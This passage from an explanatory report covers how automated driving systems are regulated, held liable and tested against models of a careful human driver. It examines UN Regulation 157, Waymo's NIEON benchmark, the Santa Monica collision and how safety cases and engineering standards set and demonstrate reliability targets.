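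The consultation closed on 9 September. Before the principles can take effect, the government has to put a final statement before Parliament.

### Germany and the European Union

In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that the state should license automated systems only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. One calculates this balance by multiplying the rate of each kind of crash by its severity, adding the results and comparing the total with that for human driving. Suppose that over the same distance people cause ten serious injuries and an ADS causes four, one of them through a mistake that no attentive person would make. The balance is positive, but a regulator looking for unreasonable risks might still be concerned about the new kind of mistake.

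Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a safe stop if it can continue only by breaking traffic law. A human technical supervisor can then approve another manoeuvre. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, for example, a human driver will often check for traffic and cross a solid white line to get around it, while the driverless vehicle must stop and wait for approval.

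The European Union has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Because these systems are complex, the regulation (available on EUR-Lex) requires documentation from the manufacturer in addition to its performance requirements and tests. The documents must show that the system poses no unreasonable safety risks to the vehicle's occupants or other road users. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon.

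### The United States: certify first, investigate later

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. They need no approval from NHTSA before selling a model. None of those standards yet measures how well an ADS drives. Federal law therefore allows a company to fit an ADS to a car with a conventional steering wheel and pedals without showing anyone how well the system drives.

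Vehicles without ordinary controls may need an exemption from safety standards, and NHTSA reviews these cases in advance. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. NHTSA now attaches operating conditions that it can change as the technology develops, so a company might start in a small area at low speed and expand later. Fewer companies may need exemptions in future, because NHTSA has proposed to drop requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters in vehicles that nobody can drive manually. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports a similar proposal for brake pedals. Some rules written for human drivers would then no longer apply to these vehicles, though NHTSA says that its proposals keep the same level of safety.

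Most federal control comes after deployment. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries, its manufacturer must recall it and provide a free remedy. For an ADS, unsafe driving behaviour can count as a defect, and the remedy may be new software for the entire fleet. Waymo, for example, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. If a human driver does the same thing, police can penalise only that driver.

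NHTSA finds many of these problems through its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. Before then, the agency often learned of crashes from the news. Under the version in force since June 2025, it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems by the end of that year. NHTSA says its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. Consumer Reports has asked the agency to also require mileage so that crash rates could be calculated.

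A federal standard for automated driving may be coming. In March 2026 NHTSA began work on performance requirements. These must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know whether its vehicle complies. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that he wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's current term ends. A phrase as open as "competent and careful" would be hard to include in such a standard without turning it into specific tests.

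The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in Congress in February, would instead prohibit the sale of an ADS unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case showing that it posed no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer would have to explain how the system recognises the limits of its operating conditions, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, and complies with state and local traffic law. But the manufacturer would certify its own safety case and give it to the government only on request. Consumer Reports had warned NHTSA that safety cases under this kind of arrangement could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

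The bill would also stop states from prohibiting the sale of an ADS that has a safety case (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*). A House subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 along party lines (Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

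A plan for automated trucks won much broader support. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, as part of a larger transport bill. Manufacturers would have to show that an automated truck was at least as safe as "a human-driven vehicle". Read literally, this standard is lower than the UN's, because ordinary truck drivers are not always careful. By mid-June the full House had not voted on either bill.

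States fill some of the gap because they have traditionally regulated drivers while the federal government regulated vehicles. One California agency requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering vehicles to the public, and another authorises paid rides. The state can suspend a permit, as it did with General Motors' Cruise robotaxis in 2023. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, officers struggled to penalise such violations because there was no driver to ticket.

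Texas has been more permissive but now also requires companies to obtain state authorisation before operating driverless vehicles commercially, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (June 2026). Companies qualify largely by stating that their vehicles meet the legal requirements, including that they can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and the state does not give the ADS a driving test.

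### A reasonable driver or a better design?

An injured person who sues a driver for negligence has to show that the driver took less than reasonable care. If the person sues the manufacturer of an ADS for a defective design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, so they may compare the ADS with another design rather than with a human driver.

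Courts and scholars often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent using the formula *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose an automated fleet caused 50 injury crashes in a year, when careful people driving the same miles would have caused 100. The company knew of a $1 million software change that would have prevented ten of the 50, with an average loss of $200,000 each. The change would have avoided $2 million of harm, twice its cost. Someone hurt in one of those ten crashes would have a good argument that the design was defective, even though the fleet caused half as many injury crashes as careful drivers would have.

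The comparison also becomes more demanding as technology improves. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars and an ADS brakes at once but still hits her. If no reasonable driver could have stopped in time, a negligence claim against a human driver would fail. In a design claim, her lawyers could point to a rival system that slows beside parked cars, or to a sensor that would have detected her sooner. California makes such claims easier in one respect. Once an injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

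Even under a demanding standard, a claim can still be hard to bring. Lawyers may need experts to examine software and sensor records, which could cost more than the damages from a minor crash. The legal scholar William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have therefore proposed treating the ADS as a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a person, and making the manufacturer responsible when it breaches that duty. An injured person would then need to show only that the car drove badly.

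In 2018 a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, sued General Motors after a collision with one of its automated test cars in San Francisco. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. In its reply, the company accepted that the car had to use reasonable care but denied being at fault. The parties settled, so no court decided whether a machine can owe such a duty.

European law often makes this choice less important for the victim. In Germany, a vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries it causes without proof of fault, whether a person or an ADS was driving. In Britain, by contrast, someone hit by an ordinary car normally has to prove that its driver was negligent, but when an authorised self-driving vehicle causes a crash, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products sold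 after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard for the victim to prove one.

### Is the conduct standard equal?

Britain's statutory standard for automated vehicles is worded much like the one it has long applied to human drivers. The Road Traffic Act 1988 refers to a "competent and careful driver" and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to "careful and competent human drivers". Even people who have just passed their driving test must meet the human standard, so manufacturers have little reason to complain that their vehicles are being compared with a superhuman driver.

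But the law applies the comparison differently to people and machines. It judges a person on whether a particular piece of driving was careless, and 30 years of good driving is no defence to running a red light. An ADS must achieve a level of safety across all its driving, and the Act accepts a low risk of traffic offences. The authorisation standard is therefore more lenient about an isolated mistake by an ADS than the ordinary standard is about one by a person, although the regulator can still penalise the company afterwards. When something fails without warning, the law is more lenient towards the person. The lorry driver in the *Weetabix* case escaped liability because he did not know he was ill, whereas a sudden sensor failure would give investigators a reason to look for a defect.

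The larger difference is in enforcement. Millions of people drive above the speed limit and keep their licences. A company that programmed its cars to speed would leave a record of its decision and repeat the offence across its fleet. The same rule can therefore be much stricter in practice for an ADS than for the average driver.

Human drivers also have to show in advance that they can drive, though a driving test provides far less evidence than the UN rules require from a manufacturer. In the United States, a state tests a 16-year-old before letting her drive alone, but federal law lets a company certify a car with conventional controls and an ADS without any federal examiner having watched it drive. Whether anyone checks the ADS before it carries passengers depends largely on the state.

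## How is a careful human driver turned into a test?

To test whether an ADS drives as well as a careful and competent person, engineers first have to describe that person in numbers. They write a driver model, a small program that specifies when such a driver notices danger, how long they take to react and how hard they brake. Then they put the model and the ADS through the same simulated emergency and compare the results. The model represents a driver with ordinary human abilities who is never drunk or distracted.

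The comparison depends on realistic numbers in the driver model, and researchers have found that two models in a UN regulation brake quite differently from real drivers. Most driver models also cover only what a driver does once danger has appeared, so they leave out much of what makes a driver careful.

### The model driver in Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that can drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The regulation dates from 2021, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's research centre. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex defines what is preventable using the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver in three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead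 brakes hard, or the car ahead changes lane and reveals something slower or stationary.

The annex offers two driver models as guidance. The first handles a cut-in as follows:

1. While the centre of the other car stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane, the model treats the movement as normal wandering and does nothing.
2. Once the car drifts further than that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk.
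3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking.
4. It brakes only if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, is under 2 seconds.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop on a dry road. It never steers.

Suppose an ADS is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h starts to move across from the next lane. The ADS is closing on it at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. If the model driver were in its place, the gap would shrink like this:

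| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds to full force | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

The model driver therefore needs a 10-metre gap when the other car drifts past the 0.375-metre line. If the gap was 12 metres and the ADS hit the car, the crash was preventable and the ADS failed. If the gap was 8 metres, the model driver would have crashed too, and the annex classes the crash as unpreventable.

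The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much attention matters compared with skill. A driver who brakes just as hard but looks at a phone for one more second needs 15.6 metres, while one who reacts on time but brakes a third less hard needs only 11 metres.

An ADS may still have to avoid some crashes that the model driver could not. The main text of the regulation has its own formula for cut-ins. It applies when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than *v* ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds needs this much time to avoid a collision.

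In the example, the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second in a 3.5-metre lane, the model driver would need a gap of about 5.7 metres at the same moment. The formula is therefore slightly stricter than the model here. This is consistent with the statement in the annex that an ADS may be able to prevent some crashes unpreventable by human standards.

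The second model, the fuzzy safety model, anticipates more than the first. It predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and rates the danger from 0 to 1. It brakes gently when the gap is becoming uncomfortable, and at up to 6 metres per second squared when a crash is imminent. A survey of the field, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as being aware of risk in good time and "competent" as driving well in a critical situation. In those terms, the second model is more careful than the first, although the first brakes harder.

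### How the models compare with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) was the first study to check either model against real emergencies. It used 38 near-crashes in which a car had cut in front of a volunteer in the American in-car video project that Dingus and colleagues also used. The sample excluded events to which the driver's distraction had contributed. The researchers replaced the driver's braking in each recording with a constant speed, then let each model take over. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

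The real drivers had avoided a crash in all 38 events, but the first model crashed in three. It braked in 34 events, later than the human in 27 of them, and the median difference across the 34 was half a second. This is because, in steps 1 to 3 above, the model responds to how far the other car has moved sideways but not how fast, and then always waits the same 1.15 seconds. In all three crashes the other car was moving across quickly. The human drivers seem to have picked up such cues sooner, since 63% of them braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, whereas the first model did so in 35% of events.

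The second model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, by a median of 0.7 seconds. In five events it was more than two seconds early, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

An ADS that matched the first model could pass the test and still crash where ordinary people do not. The second model may avoid a crash only because it had already slowed down for a small drift that a sensible person would ignore. If a regulator called that crash preventable, the ADS would have to do better than a careful human. A regulator could therefore set a standard below or above "competent and careful" by choosing one model over the other, without changing the law.

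The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because in a near-crash the human driver has, by definition, avoided a crash. But this probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events that the researchers sampled from were crashes. About two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was more like average or below-average drivers than careful and competent ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than most of them did, which makes the first model look even worse. The study covers only cut-ins in which the driver braked instead of swerving.

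### Starting the clock at surprise

A fixed reaction time is a natural result of laboratory experiments, in which a volunteer presses a pedal when a light goes on. On a real road, it is often unclear when to start timing. A car may creep out of a side street for three seconds before anyone could tell it was going to pull out. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) notes that traditional methods overestimate people's response times when danger develops fast and underestimate them when it develops slowly.

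Waymo's model driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The company accepts that nobody is this consistent. NIEON's response timing comes from 2022 work by Johan Engström and colleagues, which *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises. They measure response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expects, and treat the response as a change of belief as more evidence builds up.

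For example, a driver following another car expects it to keep its speed. At time *T*₁ its brake lights come on and the gap starts to shrink, which is the first surprise. By time *T*₂ it is plain that the car is stopping hard. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time, and the model predicts the response time from it with a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × (*T*₂ − *T*₁)

The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road. With invented values of 0.3 seconds for *a* and 0.8 for *b*, the driver responds after 0.7 seconds if the car ahead brakes hard and the ramp-up takes half a second. If the car slows so gradually that the ramp-up takes two seconds, the driver responds after 1.9 seconds. The first model in Regulation 157 does not adjust the response time for the ramp-up.

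Once NIEON responds, it reaches full braking of 8.3 metres per second squared in under 0.3 seconds, about half the time the Regulation 157 model takes. It can also swerve while braking. Waymo took the braking figures from recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. Two limits on swerving, the maximum sideways acceleration and how quickly it can build up, also come from near-crashes. The other two limits come from the steering geometry of Waymo's minivan and an assumed speed at which a driver can turn the wheel.

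The method still involves judgement. Researchers mark *T*₁ and *T*₂ by hand, following written rules for each type of scenario, though *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes ways to compute surprise instead. Waymo also chooses how good its model driver should be. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company compares its ADS with NIEON to decide whether the ADS is acceptable, and changes *a* to set how strict the test is. A smaller *a* makes the model driver quicker and the test harder, much like comparing the ADS with a faster percentile of the population. Waymo uses a smaller *a* for conflicts with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, than for conflicts with other vehicles. That seems sensible, but Waymo sets the value itself, and outsiders who don't know it can learn little from the claim that an ADS is "better than an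 attentive human".

### Replaying fatal crashes

The best-known use of NIEON is now dated. In 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, tested the software that Waymo was then running in Chandler, Arizona. SAE International published the paper in April 2026 with the same results, so the later date does not mean newer evidence.

The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, began with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the results. The researchers then excluded vehicles unlike Waymo's, such as heavy lorries, and roads that had changed or had speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72 crashes. They replaced one driver at a time with the simulated ADS, for a total of 91 simulations.

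In 52 of these, the ADS replaced the driver whose unexpected action had started the conflict, and no crash followed. This is almost guaranteed, because a car that obeys red lights will not repeat a crash that began with someone running one. In the other 39, the ADS had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early when a car edged into a junction. In three, another vehicle hit it from behind and it could not have prevented the crash. The remaining 16 required hard braking or a swerve, and the researchers ran these again with NIEON.

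NIEON prevented 10 of the 16 crashes (62.5%) and the ADS prevented 12 (75%). NIEON reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84% and the ADS reduced it by 93%. Both avoided all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming vehicles. The six crashes that NIEON did not prevent all involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. The ADS did better mainly because it responded earlier.

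The original drivers crashed in all 16 cases. An attentive driver with ordinary human braking would have prevented 10 of those crashes, and the ADS's quicker reactions would have prevented two more. That difference is too small to show that the ADS is generally better than an attentive person. But the results suggest that an ADS can gain more from constant attention than from superhuman reflexes.

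Careful driving before the emergency prevented more crashes than either. The ADS avoided 72 of the 91 simulated crashes simply by following the rules, leaving enough room and slowing down early enough. NIEON also benefited, because the researchers gave it the speed and position the ADS had when the conflict began. Some of its 10 successes may therefore be due to a lower approach speed rather than to attention. Scanlon and colleagues suggest separating the two effects by starting NIEON at the original driver's position and speed, but they left that for later work.

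Replaying human crashes also cannot show what new crashes an ADS might cause, for example by braking hard for a shadow on a clear road. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), a commentary on Waymo's announcement, points out that learning to drive well is different from learning not to make avoidable mistakes.

### A newer model of the driver

More recent work tries to explain the whole evasive manoeuvre, including whether a driver brakes or steers. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory in which people act to keep events close to what they expect and prefer. Its simulated driver weighs a penalty for colliding against its other goals, and acts once its estimate of the risk is significant.

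An earlier version, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), compares its model with 52 volunteers whose data had not been used to set the model's parameters. The Regulation 157 models were not checked this way before they became part of a regulation. In a Canadian driving simulator, the volunteers faced sudden conflicts at junctions, such as a car turning right into their lane without giving way.

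Each volunteer faced three of these conflicts, but the researchers used only the first, because response times and crash rates changed once people knew what was coming. That left 26 responses for each type of conflict. Surprised drivers are hard to measure because an experiment can properly surprise each person only once. The volunteers also knew they were in a simulator, so a model that matched them would still need checking against real near-crashes like those Olleja and colleagues used.

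### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with no driver hit a child near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. Waymo said the child had come out suddenly from behind a double-parked SUV (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026). NHTSA (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The child reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

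Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. It said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026)). That description of the human driver fits NIEON. The difference in speed would matter greatly to the child, because a car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

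The claim is plausible, though limited. If the car and the human both brake as hard as NIEON does, the difference between 6 mph and 14 mph corresponds to starting to brake about a quarter of a second sooner. A computer that monitors the road constantly could easily start that much sooner than a person.

But Waymo's comparison starts from 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly, because double-parked cars hid part of the pavement and children were visibly nearby. Under the same braking assumptions, an attentive human who approached at 13 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, so the lower speed would have helped more than the machine's faster reaction. This assumes that the child came into view at the same distance and that the driver took at least half a second to react.

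A test that gives the model driver the same approach speed as the ADS cannot detect this kind of error. It measures how well the ADS handles an emergency, on the assumption that the ADS was careful beforehand. Regulation 157, which does not apply to robotaxis on city streets, has a similar gap. The system must avoid a pedestrian in plain view at up to 60 km/h, but it has only a general duty to show "anticipatory behaviour" when a critical situation could be imminent.

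None of this shows that Waymo's car drove worse than most people would have. It was going 17 miles an hour, and many drivers would probably have passed the school faster and hit the child harder. But the legal standard is a careful and competent driver, and the average driver's habits near a school don't establish what such a driver would have done.

Federal investigators are examining the car's approach as well as its braking. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 28 January. It is examining whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at that time of day, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates crashes but does not regulate vehicles, is running its own inquiry. Its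 preliminary findings do not give a probable cause.

Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026. NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November, but that one is about school buses (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). If NHTSA decides that 17 mph was too fast for that street, the fault will be in how the car drove before the child appeared, and a faster reaction would not correct it.

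## How reliable must the machine be, and how does a safety case show it?

A driver model tests how an ADS handles one emergency at a time. Before a company removes the human driver, it also has to decide how often the system may make a dangerous mistake over millions of hours, and show that the system meets that target. Human drivers are hard to match despite their lapses, because very few hours of human driving end in a death. Test driving alone cannot confirm such low rates before launch, so developers combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case.

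### From deaths to camera frames

At the death rate that NHTSA estimates for 2025, Americans drive about 91 million miles for each road death. Driving that far at an average of 30 mph takes about 3 million hours. A camera taking ten pictures a second would record roughly 100 billion frames in that time.

Frame accuracy is a poor measure of safety, because most errors are harmless and the harmful ones usually last for many frames. So it doesn't follow that the software may misread only one frame in 100 billion. That limit would seem out of reach, since software that was right 99.99% of the time would still make an error about every 17 minutes.

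A car at 30 mph travels 1.3 metres in the tenth of a second between frames. If the software misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects her in the next, the car brakes one frame late, which seldom matters. Missing a parked car on the far side of the street has no effect.

Errors also tend to persist from one frame to the next. Suppose that two detectors each miss pedestrians in 1% of frames. The first detector's misses are scattered at random, so the chance that it misses the same person for ten frames in a row, or one second, is 0.01¹⁰, which is one in 10²⁰. The second detects 99 pedestrians out of 100 in every frame but never detects the hundredth, who is in a wheelchair. Both have the same frame accuracy, but only a car using the second is likely to run someone over. Real detectors behave partly like the second, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and whatever caused a miss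 in one is probably still there in the next.

A small measurement error can be worse than a missed frame. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. The software misplaces the vehicle by 5 metres, an error of only about 3%, but enough to put it at the side of the road instead of in the car's lane. As a result, the car carries on when it should already be braking firmly. The paper therefore counts only mistakes that affect safety. In a "safety-critical miss", the system treats a dangerous situation as safe. In a "safety-critical ghost", it treats a safe situation as dangerous, and may brake hard in front of another car for no reason.

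### A thousandfold fewer deaths?

In a paper, three employees of Mobileye, a driving technology company, put the human death rate at one per million hours of driving and argued that machines should achieve one per billion. They thought it reasonable to assume that the rate must fall this far because society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. They based the thousandfold reduction on airbags and aviation, and gave one per billion hours as the probability that an aircraft's wing will spontaneously detach in flight.

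If all American driving met this target, about 110 people a year would die on the roads instead of 36,640. The reduction is about 330-fold rather than thousandfold because the paper's figure for human drivers is about three times the current US rate.

The argument depends on an assumption about public opinion, and neither the UN rules nor Britain's Act requires anything like a thousandfold improvement. The comparison is also uneven, because the human figure includes every road death, while much of the analysis concerns only crashes that the automated car causes.

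The engineering standard ISO 21448 lists several other ways to set a target, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). One is the positive balance of risks that the German ethics commission favoured. Another is to reduce risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable, and a third is to match a comparable system already in use.

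Whatever the method, the benchmark has to fit the operating conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives illustrative figures for a Level 3 system that drives only in traffic jams, with 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight injuries per billion hours of comparable human driving. That death rate is about a thirtieth of the American average, presumably because traffic in a jam moves slowly. A system that matched the American average would therefore kill about 30 times as many people as the drivers it replaced.

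### Independent sensors and common causes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that demonstrating their target directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which the company would have to repeat whenever it changed the planning software. They proposed building the sensing system from three subsystems that use different technologies, such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car treats a situation as safe only if at least two of the three subsystems classify it as safe, so an error in one subsystem cannot by itself make the car miss a danger.

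Suppose each subsystem has a probability *p* of missing a danger in an hour, and that their errors are independent. The probability that a particular pair both miss it is *p*². There are three pairs, so the probability that at least two subsystems miss it is at most 3*p*². The same calculation applies to ghosts, which brings the total to at most 6*p*².

If *p* is one in 100,000, a single subsystem makes a dangerous mistake of one kind or the other about once every 50,000 hours. The three subsystems together make one about every 1.7 billion hours, over 30,000 times less often. The company can also test each subsystem separately over roughly 100,000 hours, instead of testing the whole system over a billion hours.

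A common-cause failure undoes most of this gain. Suppose that once every million hours something defeats at least two of the subsystems together. The combined system then makes a dangerous mistake about that often, which is only 20 times better than one subsystem alone. Making each sensor more accurate would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. To stay within the target, the company would have to keep such events to about one every 2.5 billion hours.

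Possible common causes include a shared power supply, a coating of ice, an error in a map that every subsystem uses, and gaps in training data. If engineers train all three subsystems almost entirely on upright people, all three may fail to recognise someone lying in the road. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, stages such scenes on a test track because its trucks rarely encounter them on public roads.

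The paper does not assume that the subsystems are perfectly independent. Its full formula is 6*cp*², where *c* is how many times more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. The paper predicts that *c* will be small. For example, radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras handle metal objects well but struggle in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts that cameras will miss objects in fog and lidar will report objects that aren't there.

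This is plausible, but the proposed tests cannot confirm it. With *p* at one in 100,000, *c* must stay below about 1.7 to meet the target. Two independent subsystems would fail together only once every 10 billion hours, so measuring *c* that precisely would take even more driving than testing the whole system directly. Engineers therefore have to argue from how the subsystems work that they will not fail together, and then look for flaws in that argument.

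People have common-cause failures too, since falling asleep disables a driver's eyes, judgement and hands at once. But one driver falling asleep does not make other drivers do so, whereas a software fault may be present in every car in a fleet.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this ADS is acceptably safe to carry passengers in this city without a driver". The developer divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or an inspection record. In the argument, the developer explains why the evidence supports each small claim and why the small claims together establish the large one. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that collecting the paperwork required by standards is no longer enough to justify releasing an ADS.

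The nuclear, aviation and rail industries also use safety cases. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) organises the company's case under five headings: the truck drives proficiently, it fails safely, the company keeps improving it, it withstands threats such as cyberattacks, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora tailors the case to each use. For example, the case includes claims about how the company hires and trains the people who supervise from the cab, but omits those claims for driverless trips.

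A good safety case also records possible defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the support for it. Suppose the claim is that a car can stop within 20 metres on wet roads. A recording of the car failing to stop within that distance would contradict the claim. A faulty speed sensor would cast doubt on the test results. If all the tests took place on dry roads, the results could be accurate but still not support the claim. Ten tests on wet roads might remove that doubt, but another thousand on dry roads would not.

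*LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives an example in which researchers used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to review a safety case for part of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. This part predicts how other road users will move. The review identified two claims that relied on the same logs from operational testing, so both would lose support if the logs did not cover enough situations. The review did not strictly follow the format that the researchers had specified, but the doubt it raised was reasonable.

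### Three engineering standards

Three standards, all voluntary in the United States, cover different parts of this work. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including software bugs. Engineers identify what could fail, rate how dangerous each failure would be, and apply stricter targets and development methods to the most dangerous ones. For example, if the computer that controls the brakes fails, a second computer may have to take over.

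A car can be dangerous even when every part works. Low sun may hide a pedestrian from a working camera, or the software may choose a gap in traffic that is too small. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise from the limits of the design. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues complained that no standard dealt with unsafe decisions by a working system. ISO 21448 has since partly addressed this problem.

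ISO 21448 divides driving situations according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the ADS can handle them safely. Aurora gives examples of all four combinations:

- **Known and safe:** a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder, which its trucks pass every day.
- **Known and unsafe:** an icy road, which the system was not designed for, so Aurora keeps the trucks off the road.
- **Unknown and unsafe:** a lorry carrying a wind-turbine blade, if nobody at the company had ever thought of one. (Aurora's trucks have in fact met such loads.)
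- **Unknown and safe:** a helicopter landing on the motorway, which the trucks should avoid as they would any large object, even though nobody trained them to recognise aircraft.

The developer tries to find unknown, unsafe situations through brainstorming, simulation and road tests. It can then improve the system or keep the vehicle away from those situations.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole system, including maintenance, infrastructure and support staff. The case should explain, for example, how the company would find out if a mechanic refitted a sensor at a slight angle. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient by themselves for Levels 3 to 5. Philip Koopman, one of the main contributors to UL 4600, describes it in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*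 as an umbrella over the other standards that does not replace them.

UL 4600 sets out what a complete safety case should address. It is not a test that a company can pass as a learner passes a driving test, and UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

### How companies decide to release

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company decides whether to release an automated driving system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases a new version of its system.

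| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | How likely each hazard is, and how severe its worst plausible result |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and with what effect |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How it responds to other people's mistakes, compared with a model driver such as NIEON |
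| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stuck where it should not |
| Rules of the road | How reliably it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Whether testing covers the foreseeable situations most likely to cause serious injury |
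| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each bug that staff have reported |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring on the road finds new problems quickly enough |

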